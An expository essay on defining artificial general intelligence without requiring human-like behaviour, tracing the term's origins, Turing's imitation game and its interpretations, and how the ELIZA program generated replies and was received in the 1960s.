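# Defining artificial general intelligence without appeal to human-like behaviour: the lessons of the Turing test and ELIZA

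## What does a definition of AGI have to settle?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that is competent at a wide range of tasks. A program that only plays chess is not an AGI, however well it plays. Researchers roughly agree on this, but they differ over how wide the range has to be, how well the system has to perform across it, and what evidence would show that it does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences of definition. The oldest criterion comes from the Turing test of 1950, in which a judge converses by text and must then say which partner is the human. Most later definitions instead describe what a system can do.

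### Where the term came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, presented at a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each set off an arms race. The paper defines advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and serve in practically any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud added that such systems might copy the brain's design but did not have to, and did not need to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks like running a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.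 So the earliest known definition of AGI does not require the machine to seem human. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military".

The term entered AI research separately, through people who didn't know of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001.) Goertzel had considered "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred, but its natural opposite is "weak AI", an odd label for something like Deep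 Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind.

The term AGI was meant to contrast with narrow AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AGI as a reaction by researchers who thought their colleagues had settled for machines with a single skill and lost sight of the field's original goal. The term also implied criticism of other AI research. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, contrast their subject with "run-of-the-mill" AI research. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" that divided researchers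 arbitrarily, and that many of the narrow projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

Even within this small circle, the term had more than one meaning. The 2007 book described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were built. Legg's better-known definition is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A system with no self-understanding could meet Legg's definition but not the book's.

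### Definition, test and benchmark

A definition of AGI states what AGI is. A test provides evidence about whether a particular system has it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, we can define a competent driver as someone who can drive safely on ordinary roads in ordinary conditions. A forty-minute driving test with an examiner provides evidence of that competence. If every candidate drove the same route and was scored with the same mark sheet, the test would be a benchmark, and learners would soon memorise the route.

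Discussions of AGI often confuse a test for it with a definition of it. *What is AGI?*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, lists several "operational definitions". One is the coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the coffee machine and the coffee, and make a cup. This has some merit as a test, but it doesn't work as a definition, because nobody believes that AGI consists in making coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five more varied tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a long program without bugs. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reply in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "Levels of AGI", that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them all would show that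 it is one.

Morris and colleagues keep the three things apart in their proposal. They define levels of AGI by how well a system performs and over how wide a range, but decline to offer a benchmark because nobody has settled which tasks belong in it or what share of them a system must pass. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, goes further towards measurement by tying its definition to a collection of tasks, but it also deliberately leaves the benchmark open. It avoids heavy dependence on particular datasets so that testers can use the best tests available at the time.

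The definition of AGI should be separate from the test for it because a test can give the wrong result. Suppose AGI means a system able to learn and carry out most of the desk work people do, and the test is a set of professional examinations in forty fields. An imaginary system called Almanac stores every past paper and marking scheme. It passes all forty examinations by finding the old question closest to each new one and adapting the stored answer. Then a hospital gives it a patient unlike any in the papers, and it returns the answer for a different illness. Almanac is a false positive because it passes the test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. Mitchell raises the same worry about real machines, which may score highly on the bar exam without being able to do what a person with that score could do.

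Another imaginary system, Harbour, runs a port. It learns new desk jobs within days, from pricing insurance to designing drains, but communicates only in tables and diagrams. Harbour would fail a test that required it to convince a judge it was a person during half an hour of small talk. This would be a false negative, because Harbour meets the definition but fails the test.

Both verdicts are errors only relative to the definition. If AGI meant passing forty examinations, Almanac would have it. So we need a definition before we can fault a test, and the definition must itself be checked against something outside it. Clear cases provide part of that check. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, which others dispute. They take humans as the paradigm of general intelligence and say that a pocket calculator lacks it, in a passage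 that Daily Nous quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A definition that included the calculator or excluded people would be wrong.

How serious each kind of error is depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that it is rational to accept false positives from a definition meant to trigger safety precautions early, but not from one used to settle legal rights or to declare publicly that AGI has arrived.

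### Two meanings of "human-like"

People sometimes call the goal of AGI research "human-like" intelligence, which may mean either that a machine acts as a human does or that it gets results as good as a human's. An imitation criterion counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. A human yardstick sets human performance as the level to reach, without requiring the machine to act like a human.

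Chess shows the difference between comparing a program's performance with people's and testing whether it can pass for a person. Morris and colleagues place the chess program Stockfish at their "Superhuman" level for narrow systems, which means that it outperforms every human. It would likely fail an imitation test, because a strong player who looked through its games would probably notice that it does not tire and finds moves that people overlook. Conversely, a program that played like a nervous beginner, taking two minutes over an obvious move, losing its queen and apologising for it, would convince most opponents that they faced a person, even though it was bad at chess.

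In arithmetic, behaving like a person conflicts with performing well. A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly and without error. To pass for a person, it would have to delay its answers and sometimes get them wrong, which would make it worse at arithmetic.

AI's pioneers recognised early that a machine might succeed by unhuman means. In a 1958 passage that MIRI quotes, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They cautioned, however, that there might be a device that is to human chess what the wheel is to the leg, quite different in method and supremely effective. Machines did go on to beat the best players, and chess turned out to be a poor indicator of general intelligence. Deep Blue fell short of general intelligence because it could only play chess, not because its method was unhuman.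 A chess machine that played equally well in a human style would have been no more general.

Neither meaning of "human-like" concerns what goes on inside the machine. Morris and colleagues adopt the principle that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities rather than processes, so it should not require human-like thinking or consciousness. Burnell and colleagues likewise look at what a system can accomplish and stay neutral about how. A rule that counts a machine as intelligent because of the results it achieves, however it achieves them, is a capability criterion. Some philosophers reject this restriction. Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, holds that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour, and that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence. If Maudlin is right, a capability criterion may still identify the systems that can do the work, but it will be a doubtful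 guide to which of them are intelligent in the sense that people are.

AI companies mostly define AGI by comparing a machine's performance with that of humans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares their wordings. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman describes a common view of AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, OpenAI speaks of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and Google speaks of being at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. None of these requires a machine to seem human. People still mix performance with imitation, as in the "Economic Turing Test" of Anthropic's Ben Mann, which an AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without its having revealed that it is an AI. An agent that did the job excellently but disclosed that it was an AI would meet the performance requirement and fail the imitation one.

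A definition that compares machines with humans must also specify which humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, since people's abilities vary with their upbringing, education and available tools. The objection is strong against the phrase alone, but weaker against definitions that specify a comparison group. Those definitions don't all choose the same group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Morris and colleagues compare a system, task by task, with adults who have the relevant skill. The choice matters because a machine might write better French than most educated adults in the world but worse French than most French speakers.

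### Four demands on a definition

A definition of AGI should let people check whether a machine meets it. Aguilera Briones writes that "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". Two honest testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same machine if the definition is "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", because it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. The definition doesn't need an exact threshold for general intelligence, which Chen and colleagues think would be arbitrary. It can grade systems by degree, as long as testers can work out the grade.

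It should also be hard to satisfy by a trick, meaning a way to score well that does not carry over to the tasks the score is supposed to stand for. A capability criterion can exclude tricks even though it considers only results, because a trick does not produce results on those other tasks. MIRI gives the example of Google's early driverless car, whose builders first mapped almost every road and parking lot in the country with high precision. The car did drive on those roads, but its record there was much weaker evidence that it could drive on an unmapped one. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how a system with enough computing power could attack a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles by generating every possible answer and choosing the one that fits best. Burnell and colleagues recommend private tasks that the system has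 never seen, audited by an independent party, which guards against memorised answers but not against brute force.

A definition of AGI should give the same verdict whoever applies it, as the rules of chess do for checkmate. Whether a conversation felt human varies from one listener to the next. Definitions can easily reintroduce this dependence on the judge. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) requires a definition to be operational, falsifiable and generalizable, then defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate more of them. In the paper's illustration, ChatGPT counts as intelligent about pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli if human judges or automated critics cannot reliably tell its pictures from the reference set. More discerning judges could therefore reverse the verdict without any change in the machine.

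The definition should also measure generality, which takes more than a collection of skills. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" made by combining the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI does not consider it generally intelligent because it might not cope with fairly arbitrary new problems or apply what it learned in one domain to another. But MIRI admits that individual people are also terrible or mediocre at most tasks, so a count of skills would not obviously classify humans as generally intelligent. A definition therefore has to say what else generality involves. The psychologist Alison Gopnik would abandon the attempt because she thinks there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", only different abilities that sometimes hinder one another. Goertzel grants that no real system is totally general but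 replies, in effect, that some are more general than others, and a definition needs only this difference of degree to measure generality.

The four demands are hard to meet together. Anyone can rerun a fixed benchmark that is scored automatically, and the score does not depend on a judge's impression, but developers can prepare for the test. Morris and colleagues suspect that open-ended and interactive tasks would come closer to the work people value, but concede that such tasks might need qualitative evaluation, which would again rely on a judge. Adding more kinds of task would measure generality better, but checking the results would take longer and be more expensive.

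Four families of definition do not require a machine to pass for a person. Aguilera Briones argues that such proposals measure different things, so they are not rival estimates of one quantity. The mathematical definition proposed by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises, rates a system by its ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Definitions by breadth, such as those of Morris and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues, rate a system by how many different cognitive tasks or abilities it has mastered, with human performance as the level to reach. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Definitions by economically valuable work, of which OpenAI's is the best known, rate a system by how much of the work in the human economy it can do at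 least as well as people.

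## What did Turing propose, and did he mean it as a definition?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper behind the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asks whether machines can think, then replaces that question with one about a game. He distrusted the obvious approach of first defining "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage fixed what the words mean, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, and he called that absurd.

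### The game

Turing's proposal starts as a party game without a machine. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They type their replies so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. If asked about the length of his hair, the man may say that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman does best to tell the truth, but adding that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

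Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. The original test therefore compares two error rates. If interrogators confuse the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine does well if they also go wrong in about 40 out of 100 when it plays. For this reason, the philosopher Jack Copeland (2004), introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing*, treats the party game as part of the scoring. Some commentators have inferred that the machine has to impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, since Turing later gives the other part to a man, and in 1952 described the machine as pretending to be a man. The usual modern version drops the party game and therefore has no error rate for comparison, so whoever runs the test has to choose a pass mark.

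Turing saw two advantages in typed questions. They separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine isn't penalised for lacking human skin. They also let the interrogator raise almost any subject. In his sample questions and answers, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying that it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it takes about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Given a chess endgame, it finds checkmate after fifteen seconds.

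An unrestricted conversation can therefore touch on many abilities, which makes the game more relevant to general intelligence than a chess match. But it measures breadth only loosely. Refusing to write the sonnet doesn't make the machine seem less human, since plenty of people would refuse too, yet the refusal doesn't show an examiner whether the machine can write poetry.

Turing asked whether there are "imaginable digital computers which would do well" in the imitation game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. He spent nearly half the paper answering nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. *The Turing Test*, a set of lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, concludes from this emphasis that he probably never intended to propose a test at all. The slides report 37 uses of "game" in the paper, four of "test" and none of "pass". The count is weak evidence, since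 all four uses of "test" refer to the game, three of them in the phrase "our test".

### The forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly. Interrogators would therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they guessed. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes).

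Turing gave the 30 per cent figure as an estimate of how far computers would have come by a certain date. He never wrote that misleading 30 per cent of interrogators would show that a machine thinks. In the example above, where interrogators confuse the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine that misled them in 30 would fulfil the forecast but do worse than the man.

He also gave a much later date for a harder version of the game, with no questions barred. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a January 1952 BBC discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, Turing said he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. This estimate is compatible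 with the 1950 figure if that figure describes partial success in a short game, but the two are hard to reconcile if it describes a pass.

### What Turing conceded

The game puts machines at a disadvantage. Turing noted that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Similarly, a machine might fail the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that "we need not be troubled" by it if someone nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

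The reply is sound, but it only covers machines that succeed. If a machine fails, the game leaves open whether it thinks. Harbour, the imaginary port system that learns desk jobs within days but cannot make small talk, would be one such machine. Turing could leave these cases open because he was arguing that machines can think, and one clear success would establish that. A definition of AGI has to classify the machines that fail as well.

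Turing also accepted that a machine would have to hide some of its ability. Critics had said that an interrogator could unmask it by setting sums, because of its "deadly accuracy". He answered that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In the 1952 broadcast, as IEEE Spectrum reports, he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Such tricks make a machine worse at arithmetic, but this didn't affect his argument because he wasn't trying to measure arithmetical ability.

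### Three readings of the proposal

Many readers have taken Turing to be defining thinking by behaviour. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, credits him with "an elegant operational definition of thinking", meaning one that defines a thing by the procedure for detecting it. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, says that the test is routinely understood as behaviourist. On that reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. Turing's paper gives the reading some support, because he says that his questions about the game "replace" the original question, whether machines can think, which he considers "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Readers could naturally suppose that the new questions are meant to give the old one a meaning.

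Copeland argues that Turing can't have meant the game as a definition of thinking, because he allowed that a machine might think in an unhuman way and fail. If "thinking" meant success in the game, such a machine would be a contradiction. Turing also called the game a "criterion", and in the 1952 broadcast he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". He added that if he had to give one, he could probably say only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head. He suggested the name "Grade A" machines for those that pass, to avoid assuming that they think.

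These remarks rule out reading the test as a definition, but they leave open a weaker behaviourism, in which passing is enough for thinking but not required for it. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, objects that the game would then be badly designed. An experimenter interested only in the machine's behaviour would give it a set of cognitive tasks. This would require no hidden human or deception, and the result would not depend on whether the interrogator was gullible. The Rensselaer slides give a simpler reason for hiding both players, which is that people may hold something to a higher standard if they know it is a machine.

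In *An analysis of the turing test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor instead read success in the game as inductive evidence that a machine thinks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, success suggests that the machine can simulate whatever in a person's brain matters for thinking. Some accounts go further and take it to suggest that the machine has those features itself. Evidence can be stronger or weaker, and further evidence can outweigh it. An hour of questions on unfamiliar subjects would count for more than five minutes about the weather. Someone who then opened the machine and found a script containing every answer would be right to change their mind, whereas the script would make no difference if thinking were defined as success in the game.

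The best support for Moor's reading is Turing's comparison of the game with an oral examination. Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing imagines an examiner asking the sonnet's author whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing writes that examiners use such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An oral examination provides evidence of understanding, but nobody thinks that understanding consists in passing it. Turing adds that we can't observe other people's thoughts either, and usually rely on the "polite convention that everyone thinks". But he doesn't say how strong the game's evidence would be or what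 could outweigh it, so Moor's reading has to add a good deal to what Turing wrote.

Proudfoot holds that for Turing, intelligence depends partly on the observer's response, as colour does on some philosophical accounts. On those accounts, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. Similarly, on Proudfoot's reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the game, provided the interrogator may raise any subject and the computer could exist in the actual world. Proudfoot calls this only a sufficient condition, which is consistent with Turing's concession.

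The main evidence comes from Turing's 1948 report, which ends with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote there that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are little tempted to imagine intelligence. He then described an early form of the game, in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", meaning a person who carries out written instructions. The player may find it hard to tell which opponent they are facing. Proudfoot also draws on the 1952 broadcast, where Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines. He remarked that people who see how a machine does something tend to say they wouldn't call it thinking.

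Proudfoot's reading explains why the game tests the interrogator. Its weak point is that the 1948 sentence is about when we *regard* something as intelligent, and it doesn't follow that being regarded as intelligent is part of being intelligent. Peter Millican, another philosopher, takes the same section to be about overcoming prejudice in such judgements. Proudfoot replies that nothing in the section connects the observer's contribution with bias, and that the machine succeeds in the game when the judge imagines intelligence in it. That is a fair reply to Millican, but it doesn't justify the step from how we judge intelligence to what intelligence is. The inductive reading doesn't need that step, so it seems the safer of the two.

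If Proudfoot is right, the game is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a definition of AGI give the same verdict whoever applies it. Proudfoot responds by fixing the kind of judge and the conditions. Over enough trials, a judge's tendency to see minds in things should affect the machine and the human equally. This would prevent one gullible judge from deciding the result, but the verdict could still change as average interrogators learned to recognise machines.

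### Which criticisms apply to Turing

Turing did not use his test as a definition of intelligence or take failure as proof that a machine lacks it. The complaint that the test excludes intelligent machines unlike ourselves, which he raised himself, applies to people who do. Others also turned his forecast about misleading 30 per cent of judges for five minutes into a pass mark, so the objection that this is too easy applies to their pass mark rather than to his proposal.

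Another well-known objection involves a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous stored table. Copeland points out that such a machine would refute a definition, which has to hold in every possible world, but that Turing needed his criterion to hold only for machines that could exist in ours. No real computer could store such a table and search it in a reasonable time.

Turing thought that a machine that played the game satisfactorily would answer the objections to calling it a thinker, and he allowed it to use tricks. If someone could build a program of little ability that regularly misled average interrogators under his conditions, his criterion would be wrong. On Moor's reading the problem would be less serious, because success in the game would still be evidence of thinking, though weaker than Turing supposed. Turing is also open to the criticism that the result depends on the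 judge, since he says little about the interrogator except that he or she should be average.

Turing did not offer the game as a definition of artificial general intelligence, a term whose earliest known use came more than forty years later. He comes closer to the modern goal in the paper's last paragraphs, where he hopes that machines will "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which they could do without being mistaken for people.

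## How did ELIZA work, and what did people in the 1960s make of it?

ELIZA was a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote between 1964 and 1966. Users typed on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, which printed its replies on the same typewriter. Turing had thought that if a machine could play his imitation game well, this would answer the objections to saying that it could think. ELIZA did not play the game under his conditions in the 1960s, but some people reportedly took it for a human, and others who knew it was a program treated it as if it understood them. Anyone can follow ELIZA's method from beginning to end, so it shows that even a very simple program can seem human or seem to understand.

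ELIZA generated its replies using a separate file of keywords and rules, called the script, and a new script gave it a new role. Scripts existed in English, Welsh and German. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, and people who mention ELIZA nearly always mean ELIZA running DOCTOR. The program's code remained unpublished for more than fifty years, until Jeff Shrager found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. Shrager (2021) reports in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* that the main part is only about 230 lines long.

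### One sentence through the program

Weizenbaum (1966) explains ELIZA's method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". He compares the program to a foreigner who understands only "you" and "me" but wants to seem interested. The foreigner could keep the unknown word between them, change "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and put a stock phrase in front to get "What makes you think I hate you".

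The program first scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords (the largest that Weizenbaum had tried held about 50). In the DOCTOR script that he printed with the paper, "you" is a keyword, while "it", "seems", "that" and "hate" are not. During the scan, the program also swaps the first and second person, so the text becomes "It seems that I hate you".

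Each keyword has a list of decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. The program tries the patterns for "you" in order. The first requires the words "I remind you of", and the second requires "I are", which is what "you are" becomes when the program swaps first and second person. Neither matches. The third appears in the printed script as (0 I 0 YOU), where 0 stands for any number of words. It matches, and cuts "It seems that I hate you" into "It seems that", "I", "hate" and "you". Weizenbaum's explanation leaves out the swap and gives this pattern as (0 YOU 0 ME).

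A reassembly rule then builds the reply. For the rule WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, the program prints those words with the third part of the sentence, "hate", in place of the number. It leaves out the first part, "It seems that". Each pattern has several reassembly rules, and the program uses them in turn, which delays repetition. This rule comes third in the printed script, so a patient who used the pattern for the first time would get "Why do you think I hate you" instead.

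The program never uses the meaning of "hate". If the patient typed "It seems that you varnish me", the same rule would give "What makes you think I varnish you", and an invented verb would also work. If the patient typed only "It seems that you hate", the third pattern would not match, because it requires a "you" at the end. A fourth pattern, which fits any sentence with "I" in it, would then produce a reply such as "We were discussing you – not me".

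Many sentences contain more than one keyword, so Weizenbaum ranked the keywords. His example is "I know everybody laughed at me". If the program used the first keyword, "I", it might print "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so he ranked that word higher, and the program can print "Who in particular are you thinking of". In the printed script, "computer" and "machine" rank highest. A patient who mentioned a computer only in passing would therefore get a reply about computers, the first of which is "Do computers worry you".

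The program also works on only one phrase at a time. If it reaches a comma or full stop after finding a keyword, it discards the rest of the message. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, the recovered code treats the word "but" the same way. This would explain an exchange in the conversation that Weizenbaum published. A woman types that ELIZA is not very aggressive but that she thinks it doesn't want her to notice. ELIZA replies, "What makes you think I am not very aggressive", ignoring everything she typed after "but".

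When the program finds no keyword, it usually prints a stock remark, such as "Please go on" or "I am not sure I understand you fully". Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a message, the program makes an extra reply from that message and saves it in its memory list. If a later message contains no keyword and a counter that cycles from one to four is at four, the program prints the oldest saved reply instead of a stock remark.

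The published conversation ends with this device. Early on, the woman types that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she says that her father is afraid of everybody, and when the program prints a question about what else comes to mind, she types "Bullies". The program then prints a question about whether this is connected with her boyfriend making her come here. It had saved that reply before she mentioned her father, and would have printed it at the same point if she had typed an unrelated word such as "Umbrellas", but the question reads as if a therapist had connected the father, the boyfriend and the bullies.

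### Why the program played a therapist

Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". He pointed out that if someone mentioned a long boat ride and a psychiatrist answered "Tell me about boats", the answer would seem to have a purpose. From a friend, it would seem very odd. The therapists he had in mind follow the psychologist Carl Rogers and encourage patients to keep talking. A program in this role can turn a patient's statements into questions, so Weizenbaum did not have to store facts about boats or any other subject.

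The patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking about boats, and then credits the therapist with background knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum observed that a puzzling reply may even strengthen this impression, since the patient thinks up a cleverer reason for it. But when the explanations become too strained, the patient may conclude that the therapist isn't so smart after all.

Users also had instructions that helped the program. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum writes that new users of DOCTOR had to imagine a problem that people might take to a psychiatrist, pretend to be talking to one, and stay in the role throughout. He found it remarkable how quickly the replies deteriorated when users left the role.

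DOCTOR's therapy setting reverses the roles in Turing's game. Turing's interrogator asks questions on any subject and tries to expose the machine, whereas DOCTOR's user mostly answers questions and has agreed to cooperate. Given the sum from Turing's sample exchanges, DOCTOR would find no keyword and print a stock remark or a reply saved from earlier in the conversation. An interrogator would count this as a failure to answer, but a patient might well think the therapist was declining to be distracted. Even if every user had believed DOCTOR was human, we would have learned little about how it would do under Turing's conditions.

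The trick also works outside psychiatry. Hans Pruijt, a sociologist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, rebuilt ELIZA in a spreadsheet and wrote a script in which it plays a lecturer advising students on research projects. The lecturer knows nothing about the student's subject but can always ask about method. In a sample conversation in *Social Interaction with Computers* (Pruijt, 2006), the student wants to study street violence and names aggression as a variable, and the program asks how the student means to measure it. That question would be just as sensible about almost any other variable. As with the therapist, the other person supplies everything specific to the topic.

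Weizenbaum admitted that DOCTOR contained some knowledge about the world. The rule that turns "Everybody hates me" into a question about someone in particular rests on his reasonable guess that people who say "everybody" often have a particular person in mind. The program cannot check whether that guess is right in a given case, so "Everybody needs water" triggers the same list of replies.

### What users believed

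The best-known evidence that people mistook ELIZA for a human comes from the 1966 paper, where Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that it was not human. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test", but did not say how many subjects there were, what they had heard about the program beforehand, or how long they went on believing it was human. He then sketched some experimental designs that might make the test more rigorous. For example, subjects might believe that a person in another room was typing the replies, while the experimenter made the program gradually worse to find when they stopped believing it.

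Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that this kind of research was the purpose of the program. On this account, Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine types, and DOCTOR was only a demonstration. The full title of Weizenbaum's paper, which describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines, and an outline of further experiments that survives among his papers both support this reading. But Weizenbaum never carried out those experiments or followed up his remark about the stubborn subjects. Researchers put ELIZA through controlled Turing tests only decades later.

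According to *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, a vice president of the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman once mistook a version of ELIZA for Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist there. The typescript gives Bobrow as its source. The vice president had come into the computer room one Saturday morning, hoping to use the machine for a demonstration, and had found a note about how to type messages. What seems to be the same story, in which the visitor grows furious at the replies, circulated for decades. Pruijt finds it hard to believe because it relies so much on coincidence, and notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also told it, suggested it might be a myth.

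Bobrow's account gives the story a better source than most retellings have. Despite the typescript's title, the exchange still wouldn't amount to a Turing test, because Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine and looks for signs of it. The vice president apparently didn't suspect a machine, and people who expect a colleague at the other end of the line will tolerate a lot of strangeness before they think of a computer program.

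ELIZA's most famous user was Weizenbaum's secretary. In 1967 he wrote that she had watched him work on the program over a long period and one day asked to talk with it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he added. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and asked whether he would mind leaving the room. He took this as evidence of how well the program maintained "the illusion of understanding".

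Weizenbaum told the story again, this time as a warning, in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Berry and Ciston (2024) compare the two versions in a blog post for a project on ELIZA's history. The events are much the same, and the secretary still knows that she is using a program. But he now presents her as an example of how deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer, and concludes that very short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

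Later writers strengthened the story of the secretary further. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, she "insisted" that Weizenbaum leave. Pruijt says she confided sensitive personal problems to the program, although the 1967 account does not include what she typed. Many writers have also identified her as the woman in the published conversation, but Berry and Ciston doubt this. They at first wondered whether Weizenbaum had invented the women, but in August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of the secretary's name.

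She knew that ELIZA was a machine, so her request can't show that it passed for human. At most, it shows that she felt understood by the program, and even this is Weizenbaum's inference. She may have wanted privacy from her employer whatever she thought of ELIZA, just as people who write diaries want privacy without supposing that the diary understands them. In *Machine Down*, a study of early research on ELIZA, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) suggest that knowing they were talking to a machine may have given users a kind of privacy, and that this may have contributed to ELIZA's success.

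The tendency to credit a program with more understanding than its workings justify later became known as the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston quote a 1995 definition by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who describes people's readiness to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that computers put together. This differs from mistaking a program for a person, as Bobrow's vice president supposedly did. The secretary knew she was using a program, so her error, if she made one, was about how much it understood. Telling users that they are talking to a program corrects the vice president's error but may not reduce the ELIZA effect.

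Some psychiatrists were enthusiastic about using programs like ELIZA in their work. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked closely with Weizenbaum, published *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy* with his colleagues Watt and Gilbert in 1966. He intended such programs for real patients, an idea that Weizenbaum came to regard as dehumanizing, according to Eisenmann and colleagues. In 1967 Weizenbaum published a milder objection, that the unsolved technical problems alone would postpone the plan for a very long time. In a 1972 interview he recalled that psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, whom he called "instant converts", had bombarded him with praise and urged him to develop the program for their use.

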